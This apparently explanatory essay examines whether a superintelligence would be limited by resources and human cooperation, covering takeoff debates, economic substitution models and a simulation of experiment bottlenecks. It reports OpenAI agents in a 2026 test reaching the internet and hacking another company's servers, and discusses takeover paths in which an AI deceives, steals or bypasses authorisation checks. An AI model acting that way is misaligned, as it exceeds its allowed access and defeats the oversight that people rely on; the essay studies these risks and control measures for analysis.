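# Would a superintelligence face the same limits of resources and human cooperation that people do?

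## What the question asks and the terms it uses

A superintelligence is an AI that greatly exceeds the best humans in almost every kind of thinking. As far as anyone knows, nobody has built one. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) defines it in nearly the same way and treats its arrival as a matter of national security. Besides thinking, human technology has always required experiments, energy, machines, money, permission and the work of many people. Writers on AI disagree about how much those requirements would limit a superintelligence.

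Suppose an AI has correctly designed a weapon better than any that countries have now. The AI runs on rented chips in a data centre and owns no factory. To build the weapon, it needs metals, chemicals, precise machine tools, electricity, a place to test prototypes, and time to fix any problems the tests reveal. It also needs people to sell it materials, lend it money, grant permits, sign for deliveries and run the machines, and any of them may refuse or call the police.

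The metals, machine tools, electricity and months of testing are resource constraints, which are limits set by physical inputs. For an AI, resource constraints include compute, the processing capacity of computer chips, which developers need to train and run it. The seller's consent, the lender's trust and the official's signature are social constraints, which are limits set by the need for other people's agreement, labour, money or legal permission. Either kind can be a bottleneck, the scarcest input to a process, which limits its speed even when the other inputs are plentiful. If each test of the weapon takes a month, for example, testing is probably the bottleneck. Either kind can also be a chokepoint, a step that nobody can pass without a particular authorisation, supplier or facility, such as the only company in the world that makes the detonator.

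Some weapons require more resources than others. In *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, pimpale points out that a nuclear weapon requires enriched uranium or plutonium and a biological weapon requires a laboratory, while a cyberweapon requires only a computer. An AI in a data centre already has a computer. A single answer for all weapons or technologies is therefore unlikely to be right.

Intelligence is different from technological power, which is the ability to use tools to change the physical and social world. A superintelligence could have a file containing a weapon's design without having the finished weapon. In one extreme case, which might be called the "James Bond villain" scenario, a superhuman power with few resources reveals itself too early, and people defeat it with weapons they already have.

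### Speed and control

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom sorted takeoffs by length in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. According to *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group guide, he calls a takeoff slow if it lasts decades or centuries, moderate if it lasts months or years, and fast if it lasts minutes to days. But *AI takeoff*, a reference entry on the discussion site LessWrong, counts an ascent of some months, which Bostrom would call moderate, as a "hard" takeoff.

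The same entry describes a hard takeoff as one that happens without human control, which conflates the speed of a takeoff with whether anyone manages it. In a managed takeoff, identifiable people or institutions control the scarce inputs and decide when to take the next step; in an unmanaged one, nobody can set the pace or stop it. A takeoff could be fast and managed if a government owned every large data centre, approved each training run, and went from human-level AI to superintelligence in four months while remaining free to halt at any point. It could be slow and unmanaged if hundreds of firms competed for thirty years and none could restrain the others.

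The speed of a takeoff and people's control over it affect each other. A committee would have no time to meet during a takeoff that lasted one afternoon. If the takeoff required new power stations, the people who build them would have a say in it. This is one reason why proposals to set the pace of AI depend on knowing which constraints are real.

Bostrom's term "decisive strategic advantage" means a lead large enough to let its holder dominate the whole world. Takahashi (2023), in *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence*, defines it more strictly as having an effective countermeasure against every possible move by one's opponents. By that standard, the weapon designer in the data centre has no such advantage as long as somebody can cut off its electricity.

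### Three answers

One answer is that a superintelligence would face much the same limits as people. A better mind does not make concrete set sooner or a cell culture grow faster. *Superintelligence 6* reports an objection from the writer Kevin Kelly, who thinks that faster thought would do little to speed up progress because slower processes would soon become the bottleneck. On this view, a weapon designed by a superintelligence would exist only as a file unless people chose to build it.

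A second answer is that the limits apply only for a while. The AI earns money, hires people, and directs the construction of robots and factories that build more robots and factories. The pace then depends on the doubling time, the time a growing stock takes to become twice as large. A stock that doubles every year grows about a thousandfold in ten years, and one that doubles every month does so in ten months. The researcher Tom Davidson has modelled a gradual takeoff of this kind. *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* reports that he expects about three years between AIs that can do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, and AIs that can do all of them, with significantly superhuman AI within a year after that. The model has no sudden jump, but the whole takeoff is still very quick. His forecast covers what AIs would be able to do, so any delay in building the machines or getting permission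 to use them would add to these times.

The third answer is that the limits hardly matter, because a sufficiently intelligent system would find ways around them. If the weapon needed a factory, the system would look for a different design that an existing laboratory could make to order. Or it would persuade, deceive or steal. People who hold this view usually agree that the AI lacks everything on the list, but they doubt that the list is complete, because people wrote it and know only the routes that people have found.

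### From Good to the foom debate

The idea of runaway improvement in machine intelligence is older than any of these answers. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, the statistician Irving John Good (1959) wrote that people could put a good enough machine to work designing a better one. An "explosion" would then follow, and people would hand all the problems of science and technology over to machines. Good (1962) thought there should eventually be only one such machine, under the control of the United Nations, since several might come into conflict.

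The best-known version is in Good (1965), *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. Good defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, he argues, such a machine could design better ones, leading to an "intelligence explosion". He believed that human survival depended on building the machine early. His definition guarantees better designs but not better machines, because somebody still has to build them unless the improvement is entirely in software that runs on existing chips.

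In 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky spent several weeks arguing on a blog over whether one small project could outgrow the rest of the world. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects their posts. Yudkowsky argued that throughout history, whatever produced improvements had itself barely improved. Scientific discoveries accumulated, for example, but the human brains that made them did not change. He thought an AI that rewrote its own code would get better at finding new improvements with each one it made, and that above some threshold its growth would run away, or "go foom".

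Hanson answered with an imaginary company, UberTool, which uses its tools to improve its tools, keeps the results to itself, and eventually emerges to dominate most industries. Few investors would believe such a business plan. Douglas Engelbart, who invented the computer mouse, came close to trying it in the 1960s with a gifted team and a correct idea of what computers would become, but his team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s. Hanson's explanation was that useful tools depend on thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users. He also estimated that for an AI to foom in a week, going from unimportant to able to take over the world, its capability would have to grow by more than twenty orders of magnitude, doubling roughly every two and a half hours. Yudkowsky rejected the figure. He expected that an AI would take some years of work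 to reach a critical point, then gain two to six orders of magnitude before it had nanotechnology. He said that a foom lasting two years would support his argument equally well.

Much of the disagreement was about supply chains. Yudkowsky guessed that someone who received a modern computer in 1950 could not use it to take over the world, because computing relies on a chain of chip factories. A nanofactory, by contrast, could build almost anything from cheap feedstock, including copies of itself, and so would contain its own supply chain. Hanson thought this was a common error among futurists, who imagine future machines and colonies as far more self-sufficient than anything in a modern economy. He wrote that isolated groups become more capable over time, but groups that trade become even more capable. The two were closer on automation, which both expected to increase gradually. Hanson added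 that a fully automated factory might still buy its parts from other factories.

They met again in 2011 for a live debate at the trading firm Jane Street. Hanson compared the lone self-improving AI to "the old Bond villain", who invents a whole arsenal on an island with a handful of helpers, and said that real innovation does not work like that. He was criticizing the idea of invention in isolation, whereas the "James Bond villain" scenario assumes the invention has already been made and is about whether it would be enough. Yudkowsky described how an AI could use existing companies instead. It would work out how proteins fold, email a DNA sequence to a company that makes proteins to order, and get the product by courier in 72 hours. Hanson granted that an AI vastly smarter than anyone on Earth would be a problem, but he doubted that one AI would get so far ahead of all the others. His argument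 therefore supports the first answer less than it seems to, because it has little bearing on what a lone superintelligence could do once it existed.

### Bostrom's equation and Takahashi's six constraints

Bostrom's book gave the dispute a simple form. The rate at which a system's intelligence grows equals optimization power divided by recalcitrance:

dI/dt = O / R

Here O is the effort that goes into improving the system and R is how hard the system is to improve. At first people supply the effort, and "crossover" is the point at which the AI begins to supply most of it. If O then rises in proportion to the system's intelligence, I, while R stays constant, I grows exponentially. If R also rises in proportion to I, growth is only linear. Resource constraints mainly raise R. For example, a system that has exhausted its software improvements and must wait two years for new chips has become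 very hard to improve. Bostrom judged a fast or moderate takeoff likely, partly because a project might scale up enormously just by buying more hardware, but he did not rule out a slow one. A participant in the discussion under *Superintelligence 6* objected that developers would probably have bought that hardware already while working towards human-level AI.

The guide also shows how far an ordinary firm can be from crossover. Suppose Google makes web search 10% faster. If its staff spend 0.5% of their working hours searching, the company saves 0.05% of its time and makes its next improvement about 1.0005 times as fast. An AI that did nearly all of its developer's work would be much closer to crossover, though it would still have to buy its chips.

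In a paper first presented in Japanese in 2018, Takahashi proposed six constraints that determine which of four long-run outcomes occurs. In the "singleton" scenario, one superintelligence gains a decisive strategic advantage. In the "multipolar" scenario, a superintelligence could gain that advantage, but treaties or rivals prevent it. In the "ecosystem" scenario, improvement stalls earlier, and many AIs depend on one another and on human society. In the "upper-bound" scenario, machines never learn to operate without human instructions.

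| Constraint | What it limits |
|---|---|
| Autonomy | Whether a machine can cope with unfamiliar situations without instructions, at a realistic cost |
| Self-improvement | Whether a machine can design a better one that uses the same computing power |
| Thermodynamic efficiency | How much computation a given amount of energy allows |
| Physical infrastructure | How quickly a machine can replace the hardware it runs on |
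| Relative advantage | How much extra computing helps against rivals who also plan ahead |
| Locality | How quickly a system spread over a large area can respond |

Energy is the constraint with the firmest numbers. Erasing one bit of information at room temperature takes at least 2.87 × 10⁻²¹ joules, and the switches in the modern computer Takahashi describes use about 10⁻¹⁷, some 3,500 times as much, so far more efficient chips are physically possible. Building them depends on infrastructure, and experiments on new physical effects can run only as fast as the effects themselves. On relative advantage, Takahashi notes that many prediction problems grow exponentially with the number of variables. If each added variable doubles the work, a thousand times more compute lets an AI track only ten more variables. Locality matters least at human speeds, because light takes about 67 milliseconds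 to travel halfway round the Earth, which is slow only for a machine that thinks in microseconds.

A singleton has to escape all six. Takahashi allows for luck, since a temporary lead could become permanent if its holder exploited it before the others caught up. The scheme may understate how likely that outcome is, because it assumes from the start that inventions spread after a certain time and that imbalances of power even out. It also mostly omits social constraints, which appear only as the treaties of the multipolar scenario. The table has no row for the seller, the lender or the official from the weapon case.

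As of December 2026, no known system is a superintelligence, but the strongest models often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and AI has solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics. In a test that summer, OpenAI's agents unexpectedly got onto the internet and hacked into another company's servers for days. Rogue AI, meaning a system that acts outside human control and against its operators' intentions, has therefore already happened on a small scale and without a factory.

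## How much intelligence adds when everything else is fixed

Whether a superintelligence would face the same limits as people depends partly on what made humans powerful. Some writers credit the human mind, while others credit tools and the knowledge and institutions behind them. The second group expects that a better mind without tools would not achieve much.

### Minds or tools

A few years after his first debate with Hanson, Yudkowsky (2013) made the case for the power of intelligence in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*. He asks what a mind gains by using its abilities to improve itself, which he calls "returns on cognitive reinvestment". Part of his evidence is human evolution. A human brain is only about three or four times as large as a chimpanzee's and has much the same parts, yet humans have been to the Moon and chimpanzees survive largely because humans let them. Brains also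 use a lot of energy. If larger brains had quickly stopped being worth that energy, our ancestors' brains should have stopped growing, but they kept growing for a couple of million years.

Yudkowsky knows that people read such evidence differently, and he also discusses the history of computer chips and chess programs. He proposes that each side write down a formula for how much ability extra effort adds, and then say which past observations would refute it.

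The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor take nearly the opposite view in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay that the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University published in 2025. They argue for studying power over one's environment, which people have gained much more from tools than from raw intelligence. People ten thousand years ago had almost the same brains as people born today, but they could not have dammed a large river or warmed the climate. On this view AI is another tool, comparable to electricity or the internet, and whoever uses it shares in its gains. An AI would therefore compete with people who use AI, and they are much more capable than people without it. They expect control to stay mostly with people and organisations, and people to spend more of their work working with AI and controlling it (quoted in Wladawsky-Berger, 2025).

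Their argument does not require AI to stay weak. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, a follow-up from September 2025, they find it strange that disappointment with OpenAI's GPT-5 model persuaded some readers of their view. The much stronger models of 2026 therefore do not refute the argument on their own. An AI that gained power its users did not share would be stronger evidence against it. The OpenAI agents that hacked into another company's servers are a small example.

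An earlier paper, *The intelligence explosion revisited* (Jebari and Lundborg, 2018), similarly separates intelligence, an individual's cognitive capacity, from "techne", a more general ability to solve problems, for example with technological artefacts. Over historical time, only techne has improved much. Techne also varies more from person to person. A surgeon in a modern hospital can do things that an equally clever surgeon with a kitchen knife cannot. Jebari and Lundborg infer that if machines overtook people in techne, they would probably do so over a long period, and that human organisations could control them. Their reasoning seems to be that machines would pass the worst-equipped people long before the best-equipped. But the delay would be long only if machines improved at a modest pace, and people disagree about how fast they would improve.

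In *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026), a long reply to Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, the blogger oliviahelens disputes that AI must be a normal technology if it spreads gradually, and suspects that people like the essay mainly because they want it to be true. The first objection seems right. An AI could spread through the economy as slowly as electricity did and still differ in an important way, because electricity cannot pursue a goal against its owner's wishes. That difference makes the AI harder to control, but it does not give the AI physical resources such as factories.

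Both sides make a fair comparison, but they hold different things constant. Early humans and chimpanzees had similar materials but different minds, while ancient and modern people have similar minds but different tools. People seem to have needed a certain kind of mind to start accumulating tools, and then to have needed the tools before that mind could do very much. The accumulation was slow. Our species is about 300,000 years old and has farmed for only about the last 12,000. An AI would start with nearly everything people have written down, and it would think faster. How much time that saves depends on why people took so long. Faster thinking would have helped enormously if people were mostly waiting for somebody to have the next idea, but much less if they were waiting for populations to grow and metals to become cheap.

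### Marginal returns to intelligence

Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, suggests in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) asking about the marginal returns to intelligence, or how much being smarter helps with a given task, and how soon. The marginal return to an input is the extra output that one more unit of it brings. An air force that has run out of planes, for example, gains little by hiring another pilot. Amodei imagines a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", with millions of copies of an AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and works 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. The AI has no body, but it can order materials, operate laboratory robots and tell people which experiments to run.

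Amodei doubts that such a system would transform the world within days, and he also doubts that it would add very little. He names five factors that would limit it:

- **The speed of the outside world.** Cells and animals grow at their own pace, and many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones.
- **Missing data.** Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few accelerator results to choose between them.
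- **Complexity.** Some systems are chaotic, so even a far better forecaster could see only slightly further ahead.
- **People.** Laws, habits and the rules for clinical trials slow things down, and an AI that shared human values would not want to break the law or hurt anyone to get past them.
- **Physical laws.** Chips with too many transistors per square centimetre become unreliable, for example.

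Most of these limits are stricter over a month than over a decade. An AI could develop laboratory methods that replace some animal experiments, help build a larger particle accelerator, or find a country willing to run trials with less paperwork. Amodei therefore expects other inputs to severely limit what intelligence can achieve at first, but he expects AI to gradually find ways around most of these limits, except physical laws.

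He is most optimistic about biology. He thinks about one major discovery a year, often a new tool for measuring or altering cells, accounts for more than half of the field's progress. In his view, many more talented researchers could make such discoveries at least ten times as often. One reason is that the same few people tend to make them, which suggests skill rather than luck. Another is that many of the discoveries came later than they could have. Biologists had known about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes.

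The CRISPR example is less clear than it looks, because a shortage of both insight and data accounts for the 25 years, and it is hard to say how much each contributed. Biologists worked out what CRISPR was for partly by comparing it with databases of viral DNA, which were tiny in the 1980s. A much cleverer biologist in 1987 would probably still have had to wait for other people to sequence more viruses.

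### A formula for thinking and everything else

Economists have a standard formula for how much one input adds when another stays fixed. Let C be the amount of thinking, K the amount of everything else, and Y the output:

Y = [aC^ρ + (1−a)K^ρ]^(1/ρ)

The number a, between 0 and 1, is the weight on thinking. ρ sets how easily one input can replace the other, which economists usually express as the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1−ρ). When σ is zero, the inputs are useful only in fixed proportions, like planes and pilots. When σ is very large, either can replace the other, like two brands of petrol.

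Suppose a = 0.5 and C and K both start at 1, so output is also 1. Then C rises to a million while K stays at 1.

If σ = 0.5, then ρ = −1, and output is 1/(0.5/1,000,000 + 0.5), or just under 2. The term containing C is already close to zero, so another millionfold increase in C would add almost nothing. If σ = 1, then ρ = 0 and the formula would divide by zero, but as ρ approaches zero it approaches Y = C^a × K^(1−a), which gives the square root of a million, or 1,000. If σ = 2, then ρ = 0.5, and output is (0.5 × 1,000 + 0.5)², or about 250,000.

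| σ | Output when C rises a millionfold | Output if C rises without limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | just under 2 | 2 |
| 0.9 | about 88 | 512 |
| 1 | 1,000 | no ceiling |
| 2 | about 250,000 | no ceiling |

When σ is below 1, output has a ceiling that more thinking cannot raise. The ceiling also depends on a, the weight of thinking. With σ = 0.5 it is 1/(1−a), so output can at most double if a is 0.5 but can rise up to a hundredfold if a is 0.99. Proving a theorem is close to the a = 0.99 case, which may be one reason AI has done so well in mathematics. Testing a drug is much further from it.

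Much of the dispute about superintelligence is therefore about σ. People who expect a superintelligence to face much the same limits as humans are in effect assuming that σ is well below 1. Those who think the limits hardly matter are assuming that it is above 1, and those who think the limits are temporary expect it to start low and rise. The weapon designer in the data centre is an extreme case, because its K is close to zero. If σ is 1 or less, an AI with no K produces nothing, however well it thinks. If σ is 2, a millionfold increase in C gives an output of 250,000 even with no K.

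The formula is weak here because it treats thinking as a quantity. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Karthik Tadepalli (2026), a researcher at the think tank GovAI, objects to models of AI research that do the same. He points out that these models imply that enough first-year computer science students could do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible. By the same reasoning, a superintelligence might find a design that no number of human engineers would find, and the formula has no term for that.

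### What economists have estimated or assumed

The economist Benjamin Jones (2025) took up Amodei's phrase in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* and built a model to quantify it. In the model, research consists of many tasks, some done by machines and some by people, and σ between the tasks is below 1. Suppose that σ = 0.5 and that a third of the research budget goes on equipment and other non-labour costs, roughly the US share. If the machines became infinitely good at everything they now do, research would go only 2.25 times as fast, even with money moved from machines to the remaining human tasks. With all other inputs held fixed, it would go 1.5 times as fast. If AI could improve only half of the non-labour inputs, because the rest were things like telescopes, buildings and electricity, research would go 1.44 times as fast, again with money reallocated.

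In this model, the gains are much larger when AI also takes over tasks from people. If an infinitely capable AI took over a quarter of what human researchers now do, research could go up to 4 times as fast. If it took over 90%, research could go up to 225 times as fast. Even an infinitely capable AI would have to take over about half of the human tasks to make research ten times as fast.

Benjamin Jones takes σ = 0.5 from his earlier study with Ahmadpoor, where it was the median value across hundreds of scientific and technological fields. That study compared research teams made up of different people, so it is indirect evidence about what happens when machines improve. Jones also argues informally that although a computer can do in a minute a regression calculation that would take him a lifetime by hand, economics has not advanced at anything like that rate.

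*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses similar data but gets a very different result. About 70% of research and development spending goes on labour, so the paper gives thinking a weight of 0.7, and it assumes that σ = 1. With physical inputs fixed, a millionfold increase in thinking would then raise research effort about 16,000 times, before discounting for duplicated work. With the same weight and σ = 0.5, research effort could rise at most 3.3 times. Nearly all of the difference comes from the value of σ, which is a modelling choice, whereas the weight of 0.7 is based on some data.

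For AI research itself, Whitfill and Wu (2025) made two direct estimates of σ that disagree, in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* They used data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from years between 2014 and 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to wages over that time, and they measured how far the companies shifted from staff to computing in response. A strong shift means a high σ, and they estimated it at 2.58. But the best models also grew during those years, so an experiment at nearly full scale became more expensive even though each calculation became cheaper. When they counted these large experiments instead of raw computing power, their estimate of σ was about zero.

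In their model, AI that improves its own software could plausibly set off an intelligence explosion on a fixed stock of chips if σ is above 1. With σ near zero, the process would fizzle out for lack of experiments, unless ideas became easier to find as research advanced, which they consider fairly implausible. The data are too limited to show which value is right. There are only 27 observations, and, lacking better data, they assumed that every company always used a third as much computing for research as for training. The answer may depend on whether an AI could learn from small experiments what researchers now learn from large ones.

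| Source | What σ connects | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benjamin Jones | Tasks in scientific research | 0.5 | Median of earlier estimates across fields |
| *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* | Thinking and physical inputs in research | 1 | Assumption |
| Whitfill and Wu | AI researchers and raw computing power | 2.58 | Estimate from four companies |
| Whitfill and Wu | AI researchers and large experiments | About 0 | Estimate from the same companies |
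| Tadepalli | Tasks in AI research | 0.61, with a range of 0 to 0.83 | Taken from an existing growth model |

These estimates all use the symbol σ but measure different things, so averaging them would make no sense. Most of the values for σ between tasks are clearly below 1. The one high estimate comes from a case in which the other input, computing power, was rapidly getting cheaper and the companies could buy as much as they could afford. A superintelligence could not count on buying more computing power if nobody would sell to it.

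### New methods and scarce inputs

σ can also change. It describes how well one input can replace another with the methods people have now, and inventing new methods is something a superintelligence should be good at. If biologists can test a drug only on animals, extra thinking cannot replace the animals, and σ is low. If somebody then develops a reliable test on cultured cells, or a simulation that works, thinking and computing can do part of what the animals did.

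Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti studied the American economy since 1950 in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026), using a model in which σ between tasks is always below 1 but firms can move a task from people to machines. They estimate that if machines had improved as they did but had never taken over a new task, private business would have lost 87% of its productivity growth between 1950 and 2023. Better machines would have added little on their own, because the tasks that people still did would have limited output. Because firms can move tasks to machines, the σ between machines and labour as a whole is not the same as the σ between tasks. The 87% figure is uncertain, since Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT to work out which tasks firms had automated in each year, a step they call "heroic".

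Their forecasts are still cautious. If AI continues the broad historical pattern, economic growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If AI makes the whole economy behave like the computer industry, growth becomes explosive, but only around 2060, once machines have taken over the last human tasks.

The argument that these forecasts are too low depends mostly on whether the set of tasks that production needs is fixed. *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a blog post about Jones and Tonetti's paper, objects that they assume it is. Its author expects AI to be more general-purpose than they do and to automate work sooner, and predicts growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, compared with 13% in their fastest scenario. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) also attributes most of the gap between economists and AI optimists to bottlenecks of this kind.

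Jones and Tonetti allow for new ways of doing an old task. Farmers have tilled the soil by hand, then with an ox and plough, and now with a tractor steered by satellite. But in Jones and Tonetti's model, somebody or something always has to till the soil, whereas a sufficiently inventive system might find a way to grow food without tilling. It is hard to know in advance how common such shortcuts are, because people would have to think of them before they could count them.

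Tadepalli's analysis makes σ look less decisive. He finds that AI research could keep accelerating with no extra chips or staff, even with σ below 1, if two things improve fast enough. AI has to keep taking over research tasks that only people can do now, and it has to do more work with the same computing power on the tasks it already has. He measures each as a rate of return that must exceed 1, and his central estimates are 3.45 for taking over tasks and only 1.07 for efficiency. When he drew the uncertain inputs at random 200,000 times, research kept accelerating in 49% of cases, though he warns against reading that as a probability.

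Learning the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty in this result, while learning σ, which measures how easily inputs substitute for each other, would remove only 2%. A forecaster who knew that σ was 0.6 would still not know whether to expect an explosion. σ may matter more in general, because he tries no values above 0.83, so every case he considers has weak links, and the model leaves out the computing power that experiments use.

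A low σ also makes an economy easier to damage. Charles Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, notes that when a chain is only as strong as its weakest link, breaking one link can do great damage. His example is someone who uses an AI that is superhuman at software engineering to hack the financial system or a virology lab. The attacker needs hardly any K of its own. If the attack destroys 90% of the economy's K and leaves C alone, then by the formula output falls by 57% when σ = 2 and by 82% when σ = 0.5.

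## What can be learned without experiments

A theory usually leaves several possibilities open until somebody takes a measurement. Physicists predicted the particle now called the Higgs boson in 1964 but did not detect it until 2012, and in the meantime the evidence also fitted theories without it. Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, uses this history to argue that a superintelligence could not learn everything it needed by reasoning alone. Luuk, a researcher at the drug company Pfizer, thinks that better reasoning produces better hypotheses, but that only experiments turn them into knowledge.

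Luuk also asks why Archimedes, who was probably as clever as Einstein, did not discover relativity. Luuk answers that Archimedes lacked knowledge that people gained later, such as accurate records of the planets' movements and the results of nineteenth-century experiments on light. But Luuk also lists algebraic notation and calculus, which a cleverer Archimedes might have invented without experiments, so the argument works only for the measurements.

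In chemistry, much testing can remain after the reasoning is done. By one estimate that Luuk cites, about 10³³ molecules are enough like drugs to be interesting. Good reasoning can discard nearly all of them, but a chemist needs days or weeks to make each one that remains, then weeks or months to find out whether it is toxic. Clinical trials take years. Biologists have the same problem. According to The Brighter Side of News' *Scientists build an AI that can propose experiments*, an AI system at Chalmers University in Sweden produced 1,933 hypotheses about yeast and 16 amino acids, and the researchers chose to test hypotheses about only five of the amino acids.

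Mathematicians can check their ideas entirely on a computer by writing proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets the computer verify every step. Cook (2026) points out in *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* that writing such proofs was extremely tedious until very recently. AI systems now produce them along with the ordinary version. Programmers can often run new code within seconds. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) gives such quick checking as a reason why AI has advanced faster in mathematics than in biology, where progress depends on laboratory work that takes time and money.

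### Luuk's model

Luuk turned the argument about experiments into a small mathematical model. An agent faces a pool of untested hypotheses, and a fraction r of them are productive, which means that confirming one would make the agent more capable. With probability β the agent picks the best hypothesis in the pool, and otherwise it picks one at random. β represents intelligence. Since a random pick succeeds with probability r, the agent's overall chance of success is:

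π = β + (1 − β)r

Every test takes the same time, however intelligent the agent is. An agent with twice the π therefore waits half as long, on average, for its next success.

Luuk compares a superintelligence, with β = 0.9, to an ordinary agent with β = 0.1. If half of the hypotheses are productive, the superintelligence succeeds 95% of the time and the ordinary agent 55%, so the superintelligence is only 1.7 times as fast. Its advantage grows as good hypotheses become rarer:

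| Productive fraction, r | π when β = 0.9 | π when β = 0.1 | Speed advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.55 | 1.7 |
| 0.1 | 0.91 | 0.19 | 4.8 |
| 0.01 | 0.901 | 0.109 | 8.3 |
| Close to 0 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 9 |

The advantage never exceeds 9, which is 0.9 divided by 0.1. Luuk emphasises that this ceiling does not depend on how hard the problem is. That is true only if β stays the same, and a person's β would probably fall on a harder problem. Someone who understands a field fairly well might pick the best experiment one time in ten, but someone studying a disease that nobody understands might do so one time in a thousand, which would raise the ceiling to 900. Luuk also tries lower values of β, which give ceilings of 100 and 1,000, so 9 is not a general limit on the value of intelligence.

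The model's other limit is more robust, because even an agent with β = 1, which always chooses correctly, has to wait for the tests it chooses.

### The simulation

Luuk then simulated agents with five levels of intelligence in six settings, running each combination 100 times. Each setting has 100 real hypotheses. The value of confirming one depends on which others are true, and an agent cannot test some hypotheses until it has confirmed others, much as nobody could test a jet engine before making suitable alloys. Most settings also contain decoys, hypotheses that never help. The agent starts knowing either 70% or 10% of the real hypotheses. A test takes 1 unit of time in the digital settings and 100 in the physical one.

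Two settings add chokepoints, where the agent needs authorisation to test any of ten hypotheses on which many others depend. This requirement makes each of those tests take 20 times as long in the digital setting and five times as long in the physical one. The table shows the average time an agent took to make every capability gain it could find.

| Setting | β = 0.1 | β = 0.9 | β = 1 | Advantage of 0.9 over 0.1 |
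|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% known, no decoys | 22.0 | 12.2 | 11.4 | 1.8 |
| 70% known, three decoys per real hypothesis | 97.8 | 13.1 | 11.7 | 7.5 |
| Digital, 10% known, nine decoys | 90.3 | 10.5 | 9.4 | 8.6 |
| The same with authorisation | 146 | 51.5 | 50.3 | 2.8 |
| Physical, 10% known, nine decoys | 8,753 | 979 | 902 | 8.9 |
| The same with authorisation | 10,093 | 1,846 | 1,732 | 5.5 |

The first two rows illustrate what Luuk calls the fast-takeoff dilemma. Adding decoys raises the superintelligence's advantage from 1.8 to 7.5 because the ordinary agent wastes time on them, but the superintelligence finishes no sooner than before. A superintelligence could therefore be far faster than people and still take years, if the problem were confusing and each test were slow. Luuk thinks inventing new physical technology is usually like this.

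A perfect chooser needs 902 units of time in the physical setting and 9.4 in the digital one. This ratio of about 96 is weak evidence about the real world, because Luuk assumed that physical tests take 100 times as long as digital ones. The model also doesn't specify how long a unit is. If a digital test takes a minute and a physical one takes 100 minutes, the perfect chooser finishes the physical work in about 15 hours. If a digital test takes an hour, and a physical one 100 hours, it needs about 38 days. We therefore can't learn from the model whether a takeoff could be fast, because that depends on how long real tests take.

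In the simulation, requiring authorisation cuts the superintelligence's digital advantage from 8.6 to 2.8. Luuk concludes that chokepoints slow more intelligent agents disproportionately, because they make the superintelligence take 4.9 times as long and the ordinary agent only 1.6 times as long. However, they add less time for the superintelligence (41 units) than for the ordinary agent (56 units). Someone trying to stop a rogue AI would probably care more about the time gained than about the ratio. The simulated agents also can't forge an approval or persuade an official to give one, so the result applies only to authorisation steps that can't be bypassed in these ways.

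### Six conditions for a fast takeoff

Luuk uses the model to examine how a superintelligence could cause a catastrophe within, at most, a couple of weeks. The argument has six steps:

1. Somebody creates a superintelligent agent.
2. The agent either has all the critical knowledge it needs or lacks some of it.
3. If it lacks some, it acquires the rest quickly.
4. It quickly turns its knowledge into control over something that could cause a catastrophe.
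5. The knowledge and the control together make it able to cause one.
6. It quickly uses that ability to do harm.

If the agent gets through all six, the catastrophe follows. Luuk does not claim that every catastrophe must happen this way, since one could also come slowly or by accident.

An AI that has to invent a new physical technology is likely to fail at step 3, because the tests take too long. The weapon designer in the data centre has this problem, and it would also have trouble at step 4 because it has no factory. But an AI that works entirely with software could pass both steps quickly. So could an AI that gained access to a weapon people had already built and tested, if a weak authorisation check were the only remaining barrier. Luuk accepts both exceptions. The paper's argument about experiments covers only some of the ways a superintelligence might be dangerous.

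Luuk also gives a formula for competence, meaning an agent's ability to affect the world:

Competence = IKC + KC + C

I is intelligence, K is knowledge and C is control, which means everything the agent has the access and permission to do. Each runs from 0 to 1. An agent with no control has no competence, however intelligent it is, which seems right. But the formula gives intelligence fairly little weight by design. With K and C both at 1, raising I from 0 to 1 raises competence only from 2 to 3, and the gain is smaller when K is lower. Luuk describes the formula as an accounting device and does not claim it is a measured law. It should not count as separate evidence that control matters more than intelligence.

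The paper recommends limiting what AI agents can read and do, requiring several people to approve critical actions, and adding physical steps such as hardware keys to otherwise purely digital systems. Luuk prefers these measures to limiting intelligence itself, partly because a much less intelligent AI would be less useful and its developers' rivals would build a better one. Luuk concedes that if every complex system contains a flaw that a superintelligence would find, such controls would be futile and safety would depend on the AI not wanting to do harm. But Luuk sees no reason to assume this. The AI would have to find the flaw and gain the access to exploit it, and do both before anybody responded.

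### Better tests, more tests and simulation

The upper limit on the advantage depends on strong assumptions: each test takes a fixed time and settles one hypothesis, the agent runs one test at a time, and it cannot replace a test with a calculation. A real superintelligence would try to overcome all of these constraints.

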